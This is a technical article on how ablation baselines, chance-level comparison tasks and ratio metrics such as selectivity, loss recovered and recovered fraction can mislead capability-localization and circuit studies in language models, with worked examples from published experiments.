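A score at chance doesn't always mean the model lacks the ability. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a four-option question and asked them to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, choosing from five numbers. Several models started by answering the question itself. For one of these models, the five numbers had a combined median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. The scoring rule still produced a forecast by rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.

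Averaged over three models, the forecasts scored 0.49 at predicting readers' success, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers began the reply for the model, so that a number had to come next, the score rose to 0.62. They recommend checking how much probability the permitted answers receive before rescaling. In a localization study, that check could show whether a comparison task is at chance because of the scoring rule.

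### Damage that accuracy misses

Accuracy can also miss damage when it is well above chance, because it changes only when the top answer changes. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while switching off its most critical neurons. With one neuron off, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74. With two off, it was 0.46, but "Paris" was still the top answer, so accuracy would not have changed. With three off, it was 0.000005, and "Paris" ranked 30,698th.

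A whole benchmark can hide a collapse in the same way. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed a few critical weights in two models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and accuracy on a four-option science test. In the smaller model, perplexity rose 3,663-fold and accuracy fell from 60.65% to 27.0%, close to chance. In the larger one, perplexity rose more, about 4,400-fold, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

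The larger model lost 13 of the 48 points it could have lost, although its ability to predict text had collapsed. Subramanian and colleagues explain that a model can still rank the right option above three fixed alternatives after its ability to generate text has badly degraded. The intact model must therefore score well on the comparison task for damage to be detectable, but a high score does not guarantee that the task will detect it.

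### An arithmetic task at zero

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes a localization experiment on GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In the target task, the model was given four random words followed by the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. It did so correctly 99.5% of the time. The comparison task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20, and the model's accuracy was 0.0%.

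Ablating a head could not lower accuracy on arithmetic, which was already at chance, so by that measure any head that mattered for copying would have looked perfectly specific to copying. Huang instead used the log-probability of the correct answer, in nats. Losing one nat divides a probability by about 2.7, even if the probability is already small.

Huang also had to correct the ablation. An existing program zeroed part of the attention block's output after the block had mixed the heads' contributions. The corrected version zeroed each head before the mixing. The two versions' estimates of the heads' effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

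Huang used half of the 200 copying examples to select the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to remeasure those effects. On these held-out examples, ablating one of the selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats. Across 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029 nats, and no set matched the selected heads (p = 0.001). Random heads from the same layers averaged 0.051 nats and also never matched them, so the five heads clearly mattered for copying.

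The evidence that the heads were specific to copying was much weaker. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random heads, and about 8% of random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to reporting one larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), although the effect on copying was still far larger than that of the controls.

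The result was clearer in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads. Its arithmetic accuracy was also zero, but its selected heads had an effect of 0.586 nats on copying, and the difference between the tasks was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

Huang reports differences, but we can get the average effect on arithmetic by subtraction and then calculate the ratio. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures.

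| Heads | Effect on copying (nats) | Copying minus arithmetic | Implied effect on arithmetic | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, selected | 0.412 | 0.139 | 0.273 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2, random | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 1.6 |
| DistilGPT2, selected | 0.586 | 0.492 | 0.094 | 6.2 |
| DistilGPT2, random | 0.080 | 0.023 | 0.057 | 1.4 |

In GPT-2, the selected heads were no more selective than random ones by this measure. Their effect was about 14 times that of random heads on copying and about 15 times on arithmetic. The ratios for random heads are imprecise because both of their effects are close to zero. But the selected heads had a substantial effect on arithmetic, 0.273 nats, which would not have shown up in accuracy at all. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads affected copying about six times as much as arithmetic.

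### Comparison tasks with room to fall

The most direct remedy is to choose a comparison task that the intact model performs well. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Emergent Social World Models*, where they ablated units in 20 language models to test whether theory of mind and the understanding of implied meaning rely on the same mechanisms. From 36 multiple-choice datasets, they kept only those on which a given model scored above chance, leaving 19 to 24 per model.

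Scoring above chance is a weak requirement, since a model at 27% meets it if the test is long enough to rule out luck. A researcher can set a stricter one from the size of the on-task drop. If that drop is 30 points and the off-task test has four options, the intact off-task score must be above 40% for the component to be able to fail a cutoff of 2, and at least 55% for the off-task drop to be able to match the on-task drop. A deliberately destructive ablation, such as the cruder method in *Math Neurosurgery*, then shows whether the off-task score falls when the model is badly damaged.

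The comparison task should not be too easy either. Psychologists have this problem when they test whether people with schizophrenia have trouble recognizing emotions in faces beyond a general difficulty with faces. *Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* finds that scores were close to the maximum on 39% of the non-emotion tasks, compared with 23% of the emotion tasks. The extra impairment on emotion tasks was 0.22 standard deviations when scores were not near the maximum and 0.06 when they were, though the evidence that difficulty caused this gap was not statistically significant.

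Dropping tasks at the floor leaves open whether the component matters for them. Memory researchers have debated the same choice. According to *Measuring forgetting*, some prefer not to analyse scores near the floor, while others keep them because they assume people may go on forgetting after the test stops detecting it.

### Scores that put chance at zero

Another option is to rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero on average. The standard formula is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) applies it to four-option questions. Rescaling makes different formats easier to compare. For example, 75% on two-option questions and 55% on ten-option questions both become 50%.

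Rescaling removes the 1/c ceiling but does not help when the comparison task is at chance. The probe's scores of 60% and 27% become 46.7% and 2.7%, and their ratio is 17.5, as in form B, because the factor 1 − c cancels. The denominator is again close to zero, so the ratio is still unstable. An ablation can still lower the comparison task's rescaled score by only 2.7 percentage points.

Nam and colleagues' network predicts which features an animal has. Most features are absent, so a network that always answers "no" would be right most of the time. To give such a network a score of zero, they multiplied the accuracy on features that are present by the accuracy on features that are absent and took the square root. However, a network that starts at zero still cannot score any lower.

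### What log-probability does not fix

Log-probability does give a model at chance room to get worse. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), researchers removed information from descriptions of psychology experiments and measured how much worse models became at predicting people's choices. They expressed the damage as a fraction:

(loss after removal − original loss) / (ln k − original loss)

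The loss is the negative log-probability of the actual choice, and ln k is the loss from guessing evenly among k options. A value of 1 means the model has lost everything it had learned. In 6 of 32 experiments the value went above 1, so the models did worse than guessing, which can happen when a model is confident in wrong answers.

Dividing the drop in performance by the original model's distance from chance puts tasks on a common scale, but the result is unstable when the original model is barely better than guessing, because the divisor is close to zero. Without the division, the drop is measured in nats, and the same drop in nats may reflect different amounts of damage on different tasks.

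Suppose an ablation lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by one nat on each of two tasks. The probability of the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.33 on the first task and from 0.001 to 0.00037 on the second. The ratio of the two effects is 1 in log-probability, about 2.9 in log-odds and about 900 in probability. The model has probably stopped giving the right answer on the first task, but it never gave the right answer on the second, even before the ablation.

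Huang's experiment has a gap of this kind. GPT-2's average log-probability was −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%. The ablation lowered the first to about 29% (a loss of 0.412 nats) and the second to about 0.045% (a loss of 0.273 nats). It clearly changed the model's output on arithmetic problems, which counts against the idea that the heads affect only copying. But GPT-2 could not add before the ablation either, so the result is weak evidence about whether the heads contribute to an ability to do arithmetic. Testing that would require a model that can add.

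Researchers can reduce the dependence on scale by varying the amount of damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) proposes ablating different percentages of a model's parameters, and comparing ablations that remove different parameters but degrade its general language ability equally. In a localization study, a researcher could ablate the suspected components in one copy of a model, then ablate random components in another copy until both predicted ordinary text equally badly. If the first copy were still much worse at the target task, general damage would be an unlikely explanation, and the researcher would not have to decide how to convert nats on one task into nats on another.

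## How the choice of baseline changes the result

Using a comparison task with a score well above chance removes one source of misleading ratios, but the researcher still has to choose a baseline. The baseline is the score subtracted in form B, whatever replaces the ablated component in form C, and the kind of random intervention in a comparison with random interventions. Each choice can change a ratio several-fold, and some can reverse a conclusion.

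### Which chance level to subtract

In the example with 200 questions per task, the on-task score was 60%, the off-task score was 27% and the chance level c was 25%, which gave a form B ratio of 17.5. The derivative of that ratio with respect to c is

(p_on − p_off)/(p_off − c)²

The rate at which the ratio changes with the baseline is the difference score, 33 points, divided by the squared gap between the off-task score and the baseline. At c = 20%, the ratio rises by about 0.7 per point of baseline. At 25% it rises by about 8 per point, and at 26% by about 33. Form B can also be written as 1 + (p_on − p_off)/(p_off − c), so the baseline affects the result only through its distance from the off-task score.

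| Baseline c | Possible source | Form B | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing subtracted, as in form A | 2.2 | 33 points |
| 20% | A favoured answer position that is right 40 times in 200 | 5.7 | 33 points |
| 25% | Uniform guessing | 17.5 | 33 points |
| 26% | A probe trained on shuffled labels | 34 | 33 points |
| 28% | The most common answer, right 56 times in 200 | −32 | 33 points |

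All of these baselines are defensible. Uniform guessing depends only on the number of options, but a system without relevant information rarely guesses uniformly. A probe that learns only that "B" is the most common answer will always choose "B", and its score, the majority-class baseline, will be the share of questions for which "B" is right. This baseline can exceed 25% even when the right answers are placed at random, because the most common position will be right for about 57 of 200 questions on average. But a researcher who finds that position by looking at the test answers gives the baseline an advantage the probe did not have.

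A language model may also favour one answer position regardless of the question, and the score it would get without any knowledge then depends on how often that position is right. Researchers can remove this effect by asking each four-option question four times, with the right answer in each position once. A model that always picks the same position then scores exactly 25%.

For a shuffled-label baseline, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same activations after shuffling the answers. This baseline reflects biases in both the probe and the dataset, but it has its own measurement error. With one such probe tested on 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.1 points. If that error is independent of the error in the off-task score, the standard error of the denominator rises from 3.1 to 4.4 points. Averaging over many shuffles reduces the added noise.

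Real scores can also fall below the uniform level. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 200 medical questions with the possible answers yes, no and maybe. Uniform guessing would score 33.3%, but two of the models scored 31.0% and 28.5%, so form B would have a negative denominator for both. Both scores are within sampling error of 33.3%. An intervention then lowered the second model's score to 16.5%, which is far too low for sampling error to explain. A damaged model can score this badly if, for example, it keeps choosing a label that is rarely right.

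The difference score stays at 33 points in the table because the same c is subtracted from both scores and cancels. If the tasks have different baselines, changing one baseline by a point changes the difference by only one point. For example, raising the off-task baseline alone from 25% to 26% increases the difference between the two margins above baseline from 33 to 34 points, but doubles form B from 17.5 to 35.

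The baseline can also be another run of the same system. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, studied chains of language-model agents that solve maths problems in stages. They planted an error in the first stage and let the later stages see the original problem. With Llama-3.1-8B, the chain solved 36.7% of the problems. Without the planted error, it solved 38.3% if the later stages could see the problem and 20.0% if they could not. So 36.7% is 0.957 times the first baseline and 1.833 times the second. Bu and colleagues describe the 1.833 ratio as a denominator effect, not as evidence that the error helped.

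### What replaces an ablated component

Form C has no c, but a network can't run with a component simply missing. Something has to take the place of its output. Besides zeros (zero ablation) and the component's average output (mean ablation), researchers use two other replacements:

- **Resample ablation** uses the output from a randomly chosen other input.
- **Optimal ablation** uses the constant that does the least damage on the task, which the researcher finds by training.

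Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They argue that a replacement can hurt a model in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need, and it is the only one of the two effects that shows what the component contributed. Spoofing adds misleading information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

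None of the four replacements carries information about the current input, so they all delete the same information. Each is either a constant or a random draw from a set of constants, and the average damage over random draws can't be less than the damage from the best single constant, which is what optimal ablation uses. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation therefore comes from spoofing. Li and Janson measured the damage for attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small as it completed sentences like the one about John and Mary. They also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from activation patching that takes activations from a prompt with different names.

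| Replacement | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's damage, median component | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation. The extra damage can greatly lower or raise a selectivity ratio. Suppose that deleting a head's information raises the loss by 0.10 nats on the target task and 0.01 on the comparison task, a ratio of 10. If zeroing the head also adds 0.80 nats of loss from spoofing on both tasks, the measured effects are 0.90 and 0.81, and the ratio falls to 1.1. If the spoofing affects only the target task, the effects are 0.90 and 0.01, and the ratio rises to 90.

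When researchers use optimal ablation in a ratio, the numerator and denominator may involve different constants, because the best constant depends on the task. Mean ablation has the same problem if researchers average over each task's own inputs.

Zero ablation can still be the right choice for some questions. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. The study uses zero ablation because it tests the effect of switching off a group of heads completely, and because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect only as evidence that removing the heads completely impairs the model.

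### When the replacement matters

More recent studies show that the choice of replacement value matters much more in some experiments than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy lost under zero and mean ablation. The two losses correlated at 0.988 or higher in five of the model families tested, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Units in those five families have average activations very close to zero, so the two methods insert nearly the same value. GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. Li and Janson also used GPT-2 small, so their ninefold gap may not apply to newer models.

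Li and Subramani repeated their comparison of task circuits using mean ablation instead of zero ablation. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97, and mean ablation widened the average gap between the drops from ablating a task's own circuit and from ablating other tasks' circuits by at most 1.5 points. For neuron circuits, it widened the already large gaps by 6.7 and 3.9 points, so these circuits still appeared far more specific.

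*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds close agreement between zero and mean ablation. Ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. General performance fell by 1.0% in both cases, so the ratio of the maths drop to the general drop is about 41 with zeros and 36 with means. However, the general drop under zero ablation had a standard deviation of 0.8 across four random subsets of the data. Even with the maths drop held fixed, a subset one standard deviation above or below the average would put the ratio at about 23 or 200. In this experiment, sampling noise in the denominator changes the ratio far more than the choice between zeros and means does.

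The choice of replacement matters more when other components compensate for the ablated one. GPT-2 small has backup heads, which take over part of the John-and-Mary task when the heads that normally do it are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether ablating heads one at a time can identify these backups, scoring the resulting rankings from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). This method scored 0.603 when it replaced head outputs with zeros, 0.691 with resampled outputs and 0.753 with means. A better-designed experiment can reduce this dependence on the baseline. The paper's own method, which ranks heads conditionally, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 whichever replacement it used.

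Researchers can also run the reverse test, keeping a circuit and replacing everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a paper on reading transformers directly, runs both tests. When it replaces the components it has identified, the results for three replacements agree to within seven percentage points. When it keeps only those components, the original prediction survives in 33% of cases if everything else is replaced with zeros, and in 3% if it is replaced with resampled outputs. Zeros give the higher rate because they also remove components that work against the prediction, so the higher rate is not evidence of a better circuit.

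Even two versions of resample ablation can give different results. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. They ranked each autoencoder's features by how much ablating them hurt the model, then checked how many of the top 50 had a close match in another autoencoder. When they resampled a feature's value at every token, 4% had a match. When they resampled only where the feature was active, and only from its nonzero values, 83% did. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% had a match with the second method.

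Delisle and Tan trace the unstable rankings to massive activations, extremely large values that make most of the variation in a layer lie along a single direction. Several features jointly reconstruct that direction, and their contributions in other directions cancel, so zeroing one feature breaks the cancellation. In four models, removing only the part of a feature outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. This fits Li and Janson's account of spoofing, because much of the damage seems to come from contributions of the remaining features that the removed feature no longer cancels.

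### Why sparse autoencoders score well against zero ablation

The same choice affects a common score for sparse autoencoders. To see how much an autoencoder loses, a researcher replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures the loss, which rises as the model predicts text less well. The "loss recovered" score is

(L_base − L_SAE)/(L_base − L_model)

L_model is the intact model's loss, L_SAE is the loss with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and L_base is the loss after ablating the activations. The score is 1 minus the increase in loss from the autoencoder divided by the increase in loss from the ablation. An ablation that increases the loss more therefore raises every autoencoder's score.

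Suppose the intact model's loss is 3.0 nats per token and the reconstruction raises it to 3.3. Zero ablation raises it by 9 nats, mean ablation by 3 and optimal ablation by 1, which is roughly in line with Li and Janson's median ratios. (They measured single heads and MLP blocks on one task, so the real proportions for an autoencoder could be quite different.)

| Ablation used as baseline | L_base | Loss recovered | Loss recovered if the autoencoder did half the damage |
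|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12.0 | 97% | 98% |
| Mean | 6.0 | 90% | 95% |
| Optimal | 4.0 | 70% | 85% |

With zero ablation as the baseline, halving the increase in loss caused by the autoencoder improves its score by less than 2 points, so a good autoencoder and a mediocre one get almost the same score. Delisle and Tan instead report the increase in loss directly, which is 0.3 nats here regardless of which ablation is the baseline.

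They found a similar problem with variance explained, which is one minus an autoencoder's reconstruction error divided by the total variance in the activations. In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 99.9% of that variance lies along one direction, which autoencoders reconstruct almost perfectly. Their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Using the total variance as the baseline made the unexplained fraction about 890 times smaller than using only the variance outside that direction.

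Rescaling the activations can remove most of this distortion. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, the ratio of the unexplained share outside the dominant direction to the overall unexplained share was 10.9 in the original activations. Normalizing each token's activations reduced this ratio to 1.03.

### 36 attempts to suppress personal data

Lee and colleagues studied a practical use of localization. If one autoencoder feature is responsible for a model's memory of personal data, intervening on that feature might stop the model from revealing the data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on invented medical notes, each with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They then trained autoencoders at three layers in each model, which gave 36 cases across the three models and four types of data.

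For each case, the experiment used 10 patients to find the feature whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the correct data, then tested that feature on 50 other patients with nine prompt templates. The intervention subtracted twice the feature's contribution, which reverses the contribution instead of removing it. The control was a change of the same size at the same tokens but in a random direction, and its results were averaged over three such directions.

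Lee and colleagues define selectivity as the size of the feature's effect divided by the size of the random direction's effect. They calculate it for log-probability and for a measure based on ranks, which adds up the base-2 logarithm of each correct token's rank in the model's predictions. Moving one token from second to fourth place raises this measure by 1. To count as a clear success, a case had to meet four criteria:

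- The average log-probability of the data falls by at least 0.3 nats.
- The rank measure rises by at least 1.
- Selectivity in log-probability is at least 5.
- Selectivity in the rank measure is at least 5.

Seventeen of the 36 cases succeeded when judged by the first criterion alone, which resembles common practice. Only one case, names at layer 16 of Llama, met all four criteria. In 8 of the 17, the random directions lowered the log-probability more than the chosen feature did.

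Lee and colleagues also varied the selectivity cutoff while keeping the criteria for the size of the effect.

| Selectivity cutoff | Cases passing on log-probability selectivity | Cases passing on both selectivity measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |

The fall from 17 to a handful therefore depends on having a minimum effect size, but not on the exact cutoff. In the full results, eight cases have a log-probability ratio of 5 or more, and in five of them the feature changed the log-probability by less than 0.2 nats. Two of those five changes were in the wrong direction, making the data more likely. For patient IDs at layer 27 of Qwen, the ratio was 115, but the feature's effect was only 0.014 nats. The ratio was large because the random directions had almost no effect.

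### A ratio of 1,995

The successful case has the largest ratio, about 1,995. Suppressing the feature lowered the log-probability of names by 1.06 nats, while the random directions changed it by about 0.0005. Lee and colleagues describe the control effect as near the measurement floor, which they put at about 0.001.

With a denominator that small, the ratio varies widely between prompts. Across the nine templates, the feature's effect varied by a factor of about 2 (0.62 to 1.35 nats), while the ratio varied by a factor of 9 (423 to 3,791). The random directions made names slightly less likely with eight templates and slightly more likely with the Korean one, so the control effects partly cancel in the average. Averaging their absolute values instead would give a ratio of about 1,600, and averaging the nine ratios would give about 2,200. These figures show little more than that the control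 effect was close to zero.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the ratio also supports this case. Lee and colleagues applied changes of the same size along 20 other directions from the same autoencoder. These lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.007 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.014. None came close to the chosen feature's drop of 1.06 nats, which is about 75 standard deviations from the control average. The rank measure also rose by 1.47. The intervention changed accuracy on three general benchmarks by at most one point, while two unsuccessful interventions lowered it by 12 to 34 points.

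### Random directions are not all alike

Lee and colleagues used the 20 autoencoder directions as a second baseline for the same experiment. They added it because an isotropic direction, one drawn uniformly from all possible directions, is almost always unlike the model's normal activations. They were concerned that this difference alone might cause such a direction to disrupt the model, making the chosen features look unfairly weak. They ran the second baseline for names in four of the model and layer combinations. The last ratio column below is calculated from their figures.

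| Case | Feature's effect (nats) | Ratio to isotropic directions | Ratio to autoencoder directions | Autoencoder directions with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | 1,995 | about 150 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 14 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 20 of 20 |

In all four cases, the autoencoder directions had a larger average effect than the isotropic ones, contrary to the concern. The choice of baseline matters most at layer 8 of Llama, where the feature had more than twice the effect of isotropic directions and would pass a cutoff of 2. But 14 of the 20 autoencoder directions suppressed names more strongly than the feature did, so it was unusual only in comparison with the isotropic directions.

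Whether a feature has a larger effect than the baseline can also depend on the size of the intervention. For names at layer 18 of Qwen, the feature had a larger effect than random isotropic directions when Lee and colleagues subtracted its contribution once or twice, but a smaller effect when they subtracted it three or more times.

Some of the features also allow a comparison of on-task and off-task effects. At layer 20 of Gemma, the selection procedure chose the same feature for all four types of data. Suppressing it affected names 6.8 times as much as the other three types on average. Isotropic directions also affected names more, by a factor of 2.6. Names were therefore easier to disrupt at that layer, and comparing the 6.8 with 1 overstates how specific the feature is to names. Random directions also suppressed names more strongly than the feature did, so the feature is a poor candidate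 for where the model stores them.

### A ratio pulled towards 1

So far, most of the misleading ratios have been too large. Lee and colleagues' second experiment shows how a baseline can also make real differences disappear. They chose new features without using log-probability, taking those most often active just before the personal data. For each patient, they compared the original text with a copy containing different data, and defined two quantities:

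- The total effect, TE, is the log-probability of the true data in the original text minus its log-probability in the altered text.
- The remaining effect, which they call NIE_f, is the same difference after zeroing feature f in the original run.

They also calculated the remaining effect for a random direction of matching size, and divided the feature's remaining effect by the random direction's. They called the feature indistinguishable from random if the ratio was between 0.5 and 2. Of the 150 features whose total effect was at least 0.05 nats in magnitude, 146 had a ratio in this range.

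The definitions make that result less informative than it seems. The following analysis is not in the paper. Write D_f for the drop in log-probability that zeroing the feature causes and D_r for the drop that the random direction causes. The remaining effects are then TE − D_f and TE − D_r, so the ratio is

(TE − D_f)/(TE − D_r)

The total effect appears in both the numerator and the denominator. When it is much larger than either drop, the ratio is approximately 1 − (D_f − D_r)/TE, which is close to 1 even if one drop is many times the other. The paper's averages for Gemma, each over 15 features, show how strongly this pushes the ratio toward 1.

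| Quantity (nats, except the ratio) | Email addresses | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 2.580 | 0.609 |
| Remaining after zeroing the feature | 2.504 | 0.408 |
| Remaining after the random direction | 2.574 | 0.649 |
| Ratio of remaining effects | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Drop caused by the feature | 0.076 | 0.201 |
| Drop caused by the random direction | 0.006 | −0.040 |
| Drop a feature needs for a ratio below 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.28 |

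For email addresses, the features caused a drop about 13 times as large as the random directions did, yet the ratio was 0.97. The figure of 13 is unreliable because the random directions caused a drop of only 0.006 nats, but a ratio of 0.97 is not evidence that the two drops are equal. A feature that accounted for 40% of the total effect would have a ratio of about 0.6 and would still count as indistinguishable from random.

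The only four features that fell outside the band were all for names in Gemma. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works, since names in Gemma were the only data other than email addresses that showed clear signs of memorization. But the total effect for names was less than a quarter of that for email addresses, so a much smaller drop in log-probability was enough to put a feature outside the band. For example, a feature that lowered the log-probability by 0.3 nats would count as distinguishable for names but not for email addresses.

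The experiment still suggests that none of these features is likely to be the main place where Gemma stores email addresses, because zeroing one feature removed on average only about 3% of the total effect for those addresses. To test whether the features matter more than random directions, a researcher would instead compare the two drops directly, 0.076 and 0.006 nats, and check whether the gap of 0.070 is larger than the variation across the 50 pairs of texts.

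## The recovered fraction in circuit research

Researchers who study circuits also divide by a quantity that can be close to zero. To test a circuit, they run the model on a clean prompt but give every connection outside the circuit the activation it would have on a corrupted prompt. They then measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. The usual score is the recovered fraction:

(L(circuit) − L(corrupted)) / (L(model) − L(corrupted))

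L is any measure of how strongly the output favours the right answer, such as the logit difference. L(model) and L(corrupted) are its values for the intact model on the clean and corrupted prompts, and L(circuit) is its value in the mixed run. If these are 3.0, 0.2 and 2.6, the circuit recovers 2.4 of 2.8 logits, or 86%.

The score is popular because its two reference points are easy to interpret. A circuit with no connections reproduces the corrupted run and scores 0, while a circuit with all of them reproduces the clean run and scores 1. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the ratio instead of a plain difference for this reason. A circuit that falls 0.4 logits short of the model has missed little of the effect if the clean and corrupted runs differ by 3 logits, but most of it if they differ by 0.5.

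The denominator is the gap between the model's clean and corrupted runs, and it does not depend on the circuit. Researchers who write their own prompts can make this gap large. In the John-and-Mary task, for example, they replace the second "John" with a third name, which removes the cue that "Mary" is the right answer. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports that scores on such tasks typically fall between 0 and 1.

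Researchers have less control with ordinary exam questions. The gap shrinks towards zero if the model can't do the task, if the corruption leaves the useful cue in place, or if the model picks the right option for an irrelevant reason, such as its position in the list. The gap is negative if the model does better on the corrupted prompt than the clean one. Mueller and colleagues advise studying only tasks that the model performs well. GPT-2 small answered 6% of their simplest multiple-choice questions correctly and none of their addition problems, and their circuit results for that model cover only the John-and-Mary task.

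### Three exam questions

Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 connections between components, on multiple-choice questions about marketing. Their L is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. As they added connections to a circuit, its recovered fraction varied widely and was often above 1 or below 0. They give figures for three circuits, and the gap and the difference between circuit and model are calculated here from those rounded values.

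| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections in the circuit | 5,000 | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| L(model) | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| L(corrupted) | −0.16 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| L(circuit) | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Gap, L(model) − L(corrupted) | 0.12 | −0.22 | 0.43 |
| L(circuit) − L(model) | 0.14 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Recovered fraction | 2.15 | 1.32 | −1.57 |

In Query 1, the model scores the wrong options slightly above the right one, and the circuit does the reverse. The difference between them is small, at 0.14, but it exceeds the 0.12 gap that the recovered fraction divides by, so the circuit appears to recover 215% of the model's behaviour. With a gap this small, each change of 0.01 in the circuit's performance moves the score by about 8 percentage points.

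On query 2, the model does worse on the clean question (0.17) than on the corrupted one (0.39), and the circuit does worse still (0.09). The numerator and denominator of the recovered fraction are both negative, giving a score of 1.32, which makes the circuit appear to outperform the model. When the denominator is negative, the score rises as the circuit gets worse. A circuit at −0.05 would score 2, while one at 0.50, which favours the right answer far more strongly than the model does, would score −0.5.

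The score of −1.57 for Query 3 seems to describe the result correctly, although Wu and Barez count it as a further example of instability. The gap of 0.43 is substantial, and the score is so low because the circuit is bad. The model strongly favours the right option, while the circuit slightly favours the wrong ones, which puts it well below even the corrupted run.

Averaging the three scores gives 0.63, which would pass for a respectable recovery rate. None of the three circuits recovers 63% of anything.

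### Dividing before or after averaging

With many prompts, a researcher again has to choose between averaging each prompt's fraction (a mean of ratios) and dividing the average numerator by the average denominator (a ratio of means, or pooling). In the made-up example below, L is the logit difference, and the circuit's gain is L(circuit) − L(corrupted).

| Prompt | Gap | Circuit's gain | Recovered fraction |
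|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Mean of ratios | | | 3.9 |
| Ratio of means | 7.1 in total | 7.0 in total | 0.99 |

Prompt C barely changes the model's behaviour, yet it dominates the mean of ratios. Pooling weights each prompt's fraction by its gap, so prompt C has a weight of 1.4% and the score is close to 1. But the pooled score overstates how closely the circuit matches the model, because the errors on individual prompts almost cancel. The circuit falls short by 0.4 logits on prompt A and 0.6 on prompt B, and overshoots by 0.9 on prompt C.

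Pooling also works only when most of the gaps have the same sign. Suppose two prompts have gaps of 2.0 and −1.9 logits and the circuit gains 1.0 on both. The separate fractions are 0.5 and −0.53, but the pooled score is 2.0/0.1, or 20. The gaps for the three marketing questions also have mixed signs, and their pooled score is about −2.1, compared with a mean of 0.63. A pooled gap also has sampling error, so if it is close to zero, the pooled score's Fieller set can be unbounded, like that of any other ratio.

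The best-known score in circuit research is a pooled one. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the John-and-Mary task recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how that number depends on the method. The score they studied divides the circuit's logit difference by the model's and, unlike the recovered fraction, doesn't subtract a corrupted run. Its denominator is therefore small whenever the model only weakly prefers one name to the other.

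When Miller and colleagues computed the ratio for each prompt and then averaged the ratios, the score was substantially higher than with pooling. Some prompts scored above 10,000%, and even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

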